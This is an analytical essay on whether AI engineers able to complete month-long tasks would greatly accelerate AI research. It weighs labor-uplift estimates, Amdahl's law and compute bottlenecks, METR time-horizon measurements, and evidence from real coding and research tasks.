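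Greenblatt made a bolder argument in January 2025, eight months before his cautious estimate for eight-hour AIs. He thought scaling up existing methods might automate most of a research engineer's job and help a company like OpenAI as much as making all its researchers work 10 times as fast. He gave this about a 20% chance by January 2027, or 25% if people also had time to adapt.

Greenblatt had in mind an AI about as good as a typical engineer hired by an AI company, or slightly better, but extremely fast and cheap. It would not need exceptional judgment. He thought most of the labor in AI research was engineering, and people with experience of the work had told him that taste matters somewhat but that many researchers have it, and that getting things done quickly is at least as important. An AI with passable judgment about experiments would also need to stop for help less often.

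He based his cost estimate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Fifty copies, each writing 70 tokens (fragments of text) a second for a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year at public prices, comparable to one engineer's salary. He expected the first AI able to do the job to cost more, but thought the price would fall quickly.

A skeptical reader replied that senior researchers would still limit the pace of research. They choose the company's direction by thinking, talking to one another and studying the results of large experiments, and faster engineering speeds up only the last of these. The reader could imagine engineering automation doubling the value of research labor, but not multiplying it by ten, and asked why companies had not simply hired more engineers if engineering was so valuable. Greenblatt answered that no company can hire people who work around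 the clock at ten times human speed for almost nothing.

Greenblatt's claim was about labor, and he left open how much a shortage of compute would reduce the effect on AI progress. With the constants he adopted that September, a labor uplift of 10 makes software progress 4 times as fast and overall progress 2.6 times as fast. If only engineering becomes 10 times as fast, overall progress is 1.9 times as fast. So the two arguments differ mainly in whether automating engineering multiplies all research labor or only part of it. Later evidence somewhat favors the view that it multiplies all of it. If AI did double Anthropic's overall pace by October 2026, the labor uplift was 4 to 9 by Cotra's calculation.

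### How much of the gain a one-month engineer would provide

An AI engineer with a one-month time horizon is much less capable than a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic listed what an AI would still lack if it could complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time, at the cost and speed of a person. These tasks come with clear instructions and automatic tests, and involve changing at most 10,000 lines of code. They estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress, and also collected estimates from forecasters at FutureSearch.

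| What is missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 24.5 | 16.6 | 61.9 |

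The gap in speed and cost may be smaller than it appears in the table. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that on METR's tasks in early 2025, AI was already about 5 times as fast as people and cost perhaps a fifth to a tenth as much on average. The gap in reliability is larger, because the AI engineer succeeds at only half of one-month tasks. Raising that to 80% would take about seven more months at Lifland's median doubling time of three months.

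The two authors gave very different estimates of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. At 80% reliability, Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time and Lifland's was ten years.

Their forecast implies a fairly small speed-up at this stage, although they did not publish a figure for it. They expected software progress to be 5 to 60% faster once AI matched the best people on RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour AI research tasks. By Lifland's median estimates of the gaps that remain after that point, an AI with 80% reliability on month-long tasks would be a little over 40% of the way from matching those people to being a superhuman coder. If the speed-up starts at 17%, the middle of the forecast range, and the bug is corrected, software progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with a superhuman coder speed-up of 5, or 1.9 times as fast with Lifland's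 own median of 8.5. For an AI that succeeds half the time, software progress would be 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast with either value, and the overall speed-up would be less than 1.3.

Estimating each source of gain separately allows for a larger speedup. Much of the work that reduces waste is short jobs, such as checking an experiment for bugs or watching it run, and an AI engineer with a one-month task horizon could do most of them. It could also build smaller versions of experiments once a person had decided which ones to shrink. Excluding the movement of chips between projects, the factors multiply to 2.8 at the middle of their ranges and 1.3 at the bottom. Overall progress would be between 1.15 and 2 times as fast. The upper end is probably too high, because people often overcount when they multiply such estimates.

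The gain from moving chips to the most important project depends much more on how fast and reliable the AI is. The team that needs six days to write the code for an experiment and four to run it would spend 2.4 days on coding if AI coded 5 times as fast but needed two attempts on average. Giving the team all the company's chips would then make it twice as fast, compared with 1.5 times when people wrote the code and nearly 5 times with a superhuman coder. The team would also have to notice when an attempt had failed, and a mistake found only after the experiment ran would waste the computing power that the AI was meant to save.

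## The view that compute and unautomated work cap the gain

A company with unlimited AI engineers would still need people for some of its work and chips for its experiments. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, thinks these limits will probably prevent a very large acceleration. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He described his own arguments as "not very strong" and thought that if they were wrong, a runaway driven by software alone was about as likely as not.

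### Amdahl's law

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The denominator is the share of the original time that the job now takes. If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes 1.82 times as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the work at that speed, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time and goes 5.26 times as fast.

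| Speed-up of the automated work | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.17 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 |

When AI does half the work, making it 100 times as fast instead of 10 raises overall speed by only 9%. Extending AI to nine tenths of the work, at the same tenfold speed, nearly triples overall speed. A company that already has fast AI engineers therefore gains more from widening the range of work they can do than from making them faster.

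*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists the work around the experiments: collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs, testing for safety, and informally trying out a model to see how it behaves. The list will probably grow, because training a model for legal analysis or business planning may require its own way of producing data and judging answers, with help from experts in that field.

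In the comments, the essay's author imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, with AI vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and no better at the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. The author was addressing the later milestones of *AI 2027*, which have speed-ups of 250 and 2,000, but added that Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speed-ups as small as 2.

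One reply was that an AI no better than people at the last 10 activities could still do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt replied that a superhuman coder must, by definition, beat all human engineers at every engineering task, including whichever task AI finds hardest, so no engineering work is left over to hold it back. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* accepted this and withdrew the objection to the speed-ups, but suggested that AI might take longer to reach such demanding milestones.

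The definition of a one-month engineer doesn't guarantee this. Such an engineer fails half of its month-long tasks, and it may fail at the same kinds of task every time. Its speed advantage may also be smallest on the work that remains. Erdil pointed out that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but were less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents were doing in 2025. He expected AI to become slower and more expensive as companies gave it longer and more varied work.

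### Whether people can work around the bottleneck

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but in practice people shift toward tasks that have become easier, which changes *p*. For example, a company with too few experts to grade its model's legal memos could have AI engineers build thousands of legal problems with answers that a computer can check, and save the experts for work that it can't.

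A reader of the essay took this further with an analogy to flight. Evolution needed millions of years to produce birds, but people built far heavier aircraft much faster by using only methods that worked within a few years. A fast enough AI might likewise avoid research that takes months of experiments and learn what it can from very small models. The author replied that better algorithms are only part of what goes into a model, so finding them quickly would help but would not speed up everything else.

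Using AI to write more code can also create more work for people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 700 companies from 2021 to early 2026, comparing earlier adopters of AI coding tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. The number of finished software tasks hardly changed, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks did not appear to have grown. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the code.

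A 30% speedup in coding and a 12% total gain would mean that coding was 46% of the work if everything else stayed the same, but reviewing became slower. The study covered ordinary software companies, mostly before the strongest agents were available, and AI companies may automate review more quickly. Still, the study shows that extra code does not always lead to extra output, so an assumption built into the more optimistic formulas does not always hold.

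The history of the wider economy offers some support to both sides. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of essential tasks, or "weak links". Even if the output of every task but one were infinite, total output would only equal the output of that last task. In the model, if machines had kept improving from 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, US private businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Productivity here means the output that extra workers and equipment don't explain.

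This suggests that AI engineers with a one-month task horizon would soon stop adding much if they only ever did engineering, however good they became at it, while AI that kept moving into other work could add a great deal. The 87% figure is rough. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

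Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones expects economic growth to accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output.

### The limit set by experiment compute

Computing power could still limit progress after AI had learned to do every kind of research work. One of the essay's critics contrasted AI research with pure mathematics, which needs hardly any experiments. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times as fast, would surely make mathematics advance more than a thousand times as fast. AI research needs chips to run experiments, and adding researchers doesn't increase the supply of chips.

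Economists describe this kind of shortage with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

$$\text{pace} = \big(a\,L^{\rho} + (1-a)\,C^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

Here the pace is the software speed-up, *L* is the labor uplift, *C* is experiment compute relative to its starting level, and *a* is the weight on labor. The AI Futures Model uses the same form to combine coding with compute.

The parameter ρ measures how well labor and compute can substitute for each other. When ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, and every doubling of labor has the same proportional effect. When ρ is negative, each doubling helps less than the last, because more good ideas have to be tested on the same chips. With compute fixed and ρ at −1, the formula reduces to 1/((1−*a*) + *a*/*L*), which is Amdahl's law with experiments as the part that AI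 can't speed up.

A negative ρ also puts a ceiling on the pace. As *L* grows without limit, *L* to a negative power shrinks to zero and the labor term disappears. With compute fixed at 1, what remains is:

$$\text{ceiling} = (1-a)^{1/\rho}$$

If the two inputs have equal weight and ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an infinite number of perfect researchers could make software progress at most 32 times as fast on the same chips. The ceiling falls to 5.7 if ρ is −0.4 and to 2 if ρ is −1.

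Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes an argument from Epoch AI that uses a value of about −0.4, based on US manufacturing. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. There is little direct evidence. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two versions of the formula to data from four AI companies, and the results diverged.

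Part of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland counted smaller experiments among the main ways for engineers to save compute. Erdil objects that most important software innovations seem to work only at large scale and take a lot of compute to discover. If so, a company couldn't find them by running many small experiments, and software progress would slow whenever compute stopped growing.

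Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. Researchers can therefore run far fewer experiments close in size to the largest models, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that a shortage of such experiments doesn't stop progress, but weaker evidence about how much faster progress could go, because the number of researchers and the total amount of compute were growing over the same period.

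Another argument against a low ceiling, made by a reader, is that if worse and slower researchers would greatly slow a company's progress, better and faster ones should greatly speed it up. An AI company with the same chips as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, all mediocre and thinking at a hundredth of normal speed, would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI.

The CES formula doesn't support that inference. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, cutting labor to a hundredth makes progress about 26 times slower, but multiplying labor by a hundred makes it only 3.9 times faster. A company with too few researchers uses its chips badly, and once it has enough researchers, chips become the constraint. The reader granted that the symmetry might not be exact.

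The ceiling depends on compute, so a company that doubles its experiment compute also doubles the ceiling. Erdil therefore expects AI to cause explosive growth eventually, but through the whole economy. AI would first have to automate much of the world's work, and the extra output would pay for more chips, more data and further improvements. On this view, AI engineers with a one-month task horizon could not start a rapid takeoff inside a single company.

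### How much the ceiling matters for one-month engineers

Most of the dispute about ceilings concerns far more labor than AI engineers with a one-month task horizon are likely to provide. The table shows the software speed-up for different increases in labor, with experiment compute held fixed and labor and compute weighted equally.

| Labor uplift | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
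| 4 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.77 | 2.45 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.99 | 3.92 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 10.4 | 4.85 | 2.00 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 19.9 | 5.52 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.66 | 2 |

At a labor uplift of 10, a ceiling of 32 (ρ = −0.2) lowers the software speed-up only slightly, from 3.2 to 2.8. Even a ceiling below 6 (ρ = −0.4) leaves it at about 2.4. If software supplies 55% of AI progress, the overall speed-ups are 2.2 with no ceiling, 2.0 at ρ = −0.2 and 1.8 at ρ = −0.4. Only ρ = −1 gives a much lower overall speed-up, 1.45.

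Forethought reaches a similar conclusion, that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference early on, while AI labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. This seems wrong at the upper end of that range, because with a thousand times as much labor, software progress is three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. But a thousandfold increase in labor would need something close to full automation.

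The weight on labor matters more than ρ at this stage. Greenblatt considered weights from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. With ρ at −0.2 and a labor uplift of 10, the software speed-up is 1.8 at a weight of 0.3 and 4.5 at a weight of 0.7. The corresponding ceilings are about 6 and 411, so ρ alone gives little information about the ceiling.

The work that AI can't do limits the gain at least as much as compute does. Suppose one-month engineers made engineering instantaneous but helped with nothing else, and researchers could not change their mix of work. If engineering were half of all research labor, Amdahl's law would limit the labor uplift to a factor of 2. The overall speed-up would then be 1.23 with no compute ceiling and 1.18 at ρ = −1, so the ceiling would hardly matter. If engineering were nine tenths of the labor, the uplift could reach 10, and the overall speed-up would be between 1.45 and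 2.2. The skeptics' best argument about one-month engineers is therefore that people would still have to do too much of the research. A shortage of compute becomes the stronger objection later, when AI can do that work too.

The lowest cap already looks doubtful. With ρ = −1 and equal weights, the pace of software progress can at most double, and overall progress can be at most 1.55 times as fast. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's overall pace had doubled, which is well above this cap, although the low end of METR's range is still consistent with it.

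### Erdil's argument that some weaknesses will persist

Erdil had earlier argued, in a 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo titled *AI Timelines*, that AI would remain unable to do important parts of an engineer's job. Kokotajlo's median estimate of how long it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs people did remotely at the time was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

In the future that Erdil considered typical, AI ten years later would be very good at some things and strangely bad at others. His example was GPT-4, which could write working programs but reportedly couldn't play tic-tac-toe. He expected engineers to benefit more than most people, but thought AI might lose track in long chains of reasoning, fail to work out why complex code ran too slowly, and have poor intuitions about which research to pursue. AI with these weaknesses would be unable to automate AI research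 or manage an AI company.

Cotra agreed that AI was much worse than people at learning unfamiliar things. People can learn to run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah, and she doubted that AI would soon transfer its skills that far. But she thought an AI trained directly for machine-learning engineering could speed up research without that ability, much as a grizzly bear catches salmon by instinct. Erdil said he would move substantially toward shorter timelines if transfer improved enough that, by 2025, an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a completely new kind after about an hour of play.

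Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, expected the weaknesses to shrink within a few years and thought they wouldn't hold research back much in the meantime. He guessed that his team could work about 10 times as fast with AI engineers that thought at 10 times human speed, even if people still did the science. Cotra thought the first systems that seemed to do an engineer's job would give a much smaller speedup, because companies would need time to reorganize their work around them.

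Erdil's predictions with specific timeframes have turned out much too slow. He suggested that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, less than two years later. He expected individual AI companies to reach annual revenues of around $30 billion in ten years. A reader who reviewed the dialogue in early 2025 noted that OpenAI's revenue was $4 billion in 2024 and that the trend pointed to about $30 billion in 2026.

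Erdil responded by cutting his median estimate of the time until remote work is automated from 40 years to 30, citing revenue in particular. He didn't cut it further because he thought progress on staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently was still roughly on trend. By April 2025 his median was about 20 years. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked predictions by Erdil and other forecasters, and everyone who revised their predictions between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

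Of the weaknesses he named, losing track of long programming work is no longer a general limit, judging by Greenblatt's trials with very large software projects. In writing published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt said he expected the horizon on easily checked software tasks to reach years to decades by the end of 2026. His trials also showed that poor research judgment, another of the weaknesses, lasted longer.

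Work that is hard to check has also been slower to automate, even when it is mostly code. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reproduce an interactive website for a complex economic model. The agent built a site that worked but had too many factual errors and missing parts for the researcher to use. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027.

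## Whether a one-month test result means a month of real research engineering

In November 2026, the best AI models had a measured time horizon of about one working week on METR's test tasks, roughly two doublings short of one month. Horizons look much shorter on the work that AI companies give their own agents, and may already exceed a month on large programming jobs that a computer can check. A forecast that starts from "one-month engineers" therefore depends heavily on which tasks the month refers to.

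### Where measured horizons stand

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest capability update on November 20, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended work than the previous set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models with a task horizon of about a week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

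When METR introduced the time-horizon measure in 2025, horizons were doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes late that year, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in March was at least 16 hours, with a wide uncertainty interval. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mythos was the last model on the original chart, which ended in May.

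By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) pointed out that METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few unsolved tasks left, METR could hardly distinguish a model that struggles at 15 hours from one that struggles at 50. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that it had to build new tasks, because most of the old ones had taken people eight hours or less.

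Longer tasks take more skilled work to calibrate. METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Doing the same for 30 one-month tasks would take about 20,000 hours of skilled work, roughly eight times as much as the whole 2025 study. Nguyen and Fithian found that even in the old task set, 29% of task lengths were experts' estimates rather than measured times. In the new set, most task lengths are estimates.

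Errors in these times affect the estimated horizon more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the older analysis with the uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a one-week result could mean anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the growth rate could be wrong too.

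### Forecasts of the one-month mark

METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure projected that the long-run trend would reach one month in 2030, close to the 2025 paper's mid-2029. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives the latest date. It ties the growth of horizons to the growth of computing power, so if companies add compute more slowly, AI reaches the one-month mark in 2033. Harder milestones are delayed more than easier ones. If each further increase in compute also brings a smaller gain, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

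Models have since reached about a week, and extending the trend from there gives much earlier dates.

| Basis of the forecast | One-month horizon |
|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, central estimate, 2025 | Mid-2029 |
| METR, long-run trend, January 2026 | 2030 |
| Slower growth in compute, November 2025 | 2033 |
| One week in November 2026, doubling every 7 months | Early 2028 |
| One week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | Mid-2027 |

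With the faster doubling time, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon moves the date by about four months either way, so it would fall between early and late 2027. A slowdown in compute could still delay the date, but it would affect only the two remaining doublings.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper from October, also extends the trend to 167 hours. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, where the measurements become unreliable, so its trend line runs more than three doublings past the last model it includes. Its date ranges reflect the choice of models but not uncertainty about the tasks.

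In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a task horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours. The November result is above her January median and well below her March forecast, although she was forecasting for tasks like METR's older ones.

### How a test task differs from the job

In each of METR's tasks, the AI gets written instructions and everything else it needs, works alone, and hands in a result that a program usually scores. An engineer at an AI company might instead hear that a training run has slowed since last week, find that another team changed how the data is stored, and have to agree with that team on a fix.

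METR pointed out in its January note that most month-long jobs involve collaboration, while its tasks at the time included no back-and-forth with a person. The tests therefore could not show what a very long horizon would mean. For example, an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project unaided.

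Automatic scoring also favors AI. Companies train their models on problems that a program can grade, so a test made of such problems resembles the training. The November update added some tasks that people grade. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few human-graded tasks to predict how fast models will get better at them.

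Reliability creates another gap. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, a ratio of about 10, compared with 4 to 6 in the 2025 paper. If that ratio held at a one-month 50% horizon, the AI would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 16 hours, or two working days. The ratio is uncertain because METR fits a curve with just two parameters, so improvement on very hard tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon.

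An 80% success rate is too low for some work. METR's note says that certain tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are damaging or hard to notice. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty, but its whole set had 228 tasks in early 2026.

Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the human work, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably get stuck on more complicated problems, which will each take a person longer to sort out. To estimate an engineering speed-up from a horizon, someone would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and fixing code.

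The best evidence on real research tasks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's internal use of coding agents. Working alone, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, the 50% horizon on this work is around two or three hours, less than a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks.

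At 80% reliability the difference is even larger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The companies' 80% horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of AI ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

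Greenblatt had expected a much smaller difference. In March 2026, he thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, and that the gap was not growing quickly. Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled between June and the autumn. If Naam is right about the growth, AI will reach a one-month horizon on company tasks long after it does on METR's.

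### People who already know the code

The comparison also depends on whose time is used to measure a task's length. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its maintainers did. METR's test times come from people who, like those contractors, are new to the task, but a company would more naturally measure a task by how long it takes its own staff.

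If the same ratio applies elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take someone who knows the code between 2.2 and 8 hours. OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks mostly fall within that range. METR's one-week horizon and OpenAI's 46% success rate could therefore reflect about the same ability, if OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own researchers would need.

It is disputed whether maintainers' advantage over newcomers would be as large on a month-long task. It might shrink, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once. Suppose a maintainer can fix a problem in one hour, while a newcomer spends nine hours learning the code and one hour on the fix. The newcomer takes ten times as long. On a job that takes the maintainer 158 hours, the same nine hours of learning would bring the newcomer's total to 167, only 6% more. A one-month test result would then correspond to nearly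 a month of an experienced employee's work.

The opposing argument is that a longer job involves more of the code and more of the decisions behind it, so the newcomer has to keep learning. If newcomers still took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a month of their work would equal only 9 to 33 hours of a maintainer's. New employees need about a month to become productive, which suggests that nine hours is far too little time to learn a company's systems. If learning took 120 of the month's 167 hours, the newcomer would work at the maintainer's pace for the other 47, or a little over a week.

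The answer probably depends on the job. Building a separate tool requires little knowledge of what colleagues have done, so people who already know the project should have less of an advantage. Research code changes constantly, and the person who chose a strange setting may be the only one who knows the reason for it. An AI can read a large codebase much faster than a new employee can, but that doesn't help with knowledge that nobody wrote down.

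### Large jobs that are easy to check

Greenblatt estimates that AI may have passed the one-month mark in early 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The estimate, published by Redwood Research, assumes the AI can spend about as much on computing as a person would cost for the same job. At 90% reliability the horizon is much shorter, and Greenblatt expected it to be closer to hours or days than months even at the end of 2026.

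An AI that notices and fixes its mistakes can keep working on a project of any length, so beyond some level of skill each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last. Greenblatt thinks AI had already reached that stage on these tasks. This requires the AI to be able to check its own work as it goes. Greenblatt expects far worse performance on tasks where the company can grade the result during training but the AI can't grade it on the job.

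Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), is a clear example. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, and it had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Claude rewrote it in another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Even a person translating and testing 100 lines an hour would have needed 5,350 hours, or 32 working months.

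The job was very large but unusually well defined. The new program had to do what the old one did, so the AI could run both on the same input and look for differences. Nobody had to decide what Bun was for or whether a new feature was worth adding. Separate agents could also translate much of the code, each comparing its part with the original.

The port shows that AI can do years' worth of programming under supervision, but a single success doesn't establish a 50% horizon of that length, because it doesn't show how many similar attempts would fail. Greenblatt's own trials of very large software projects also needed some human help. He spent one or two hours writing guidance, and later had to remind the AI of its priorities and tell it to continue when it stopped too early. The resulting code was low quality.

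Only some of the work at an AI company is like this. Testing different prompts qualifies if there is a cheap and reliable benchmark. Greenblatt was unsure whether building practice environments for training qualifies, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is sound. Speeding up a full-size training run mostly doesn't qualify, because the company can confirm that a change works only by running an expensive experiment.

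When Greenblatt used AI to automate small AI safety projects, it managed straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Its main weakness was poor judgment about what to do and whether the results were good. He often compensated by having it do the project much more thoroughly than a person would, including a lot of low-value work.

### Whether long projects are bundles of shorter tasks

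A software port that takes years of human labor may contain no single part that takes more than a few days. That suggests measuring AI instead by the longest task it can do that cannot be split among workers who each stay only briefly. On this measure, a year-long project counts as a one-day task if an unlimited supply of competent people could finish it by working one day each and leaving notes for whoever comes next, because nobody would need to understand more of the project than they could learn in a day.

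A colleague of Cotra's at METR proposed a related measure, the calendar time a large team would need. The two measures can differ. For example, a long chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, takes a team a long time, but workers can hand it over easily if every result fits on a sheet of paper.

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argued that tasks become easier to split as they get longer. Finding one bug may take an hour, and several people could not usefully share the work because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game takes a day, and its parts depend on each other so much that one person would probably finish it fastest. But in a month-long project to build an online shop, one person can work on the checkout while another handles the inventory. Cotra suspected that many projects lasting months are collections of tasks that take a few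 weeks each, much as a test with a hundred arithmetic questions is a collection of 30-second tasks.

If this were completely true, AI agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would carry it out, and all would keep records. AI is cheap and tireless enough to write far more documentation than people do.

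Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a project benefit from a general understanding that their task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without that understanding to do it might take two months, more than four times the 80-hour limit.

Horizon measurements partly test this idea. If long tasks are bundles of smaller parts, horizons based on one person's working time should start to grow faster than exponentially once AI can do the parts. Cotra expected this to begin at around the level models had reached in early 2026. Greenblatt saw signs of it on easily checked software, but METR's November update still showed a steady exponential trend.

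Research is harder to split because its results can change the goal. Suppose a company wants to know why a new training method helps its small models but not its large ones. It divides the project into ten two-week pieces, most of which compare the method across model sizes. The second piece shows that the small models only seemed to improve because of a flaw in the test. An agent assigned to the seventh piece could still follow its instructions perfectly and produce nothing useful. Someone has to recognize that the result matters, cancel most of the plan and decide what to study instead.

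AI agents could do that too, if a newcomer could understand the project quickly enough. Suppose the goal changes once a month and it takes a week to read the records and make a new plan. Each round of planning then fits easily within an 80-hour horizon, and the project can continue for as long as necessary. But if the planner needs two months of involvement to see what a surprising result means, the agents will keep working on an outdated plan. The horizon a project requires therefore depends on how long it takes to understand the project well enough to redirect it.

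Undetected failures are a further problem. Suppose an AI has ten pieces of work to complete, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it notices every failure and tries again, it finishes all ten after an average of two attempts per piece. If it misses one failure in fifty, the chance that all ten accepted results are correct is 82%. That chance drops to 16% if it misses one failure in five.

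Software tests keep the number of unnoticed failures low in a job like the Bun port. In research, though, a bad idea and a bug in the experiment can look the same, since in both cases the model fails to improve. An agent that mistakes the bug for a bad idea will record a false conclusion, and later plans will build on it.

Current models are not good at catching such mistakes in their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. At a company using one-month engineers with these habits, people would still have to check the findings and revise the plan, even if agents wrote all the code.

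## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take about 20% longer to complete tasks. The developers worked on real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, according to a July 2026 METR note on research at Anthropic.

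Some of the slowdown probably came from inexperience, and both the tools and their users have improved since then. The trial still matters because people who had just finished the work thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and much of the evidence about AI companies comes from asking employees how much faster they have become.

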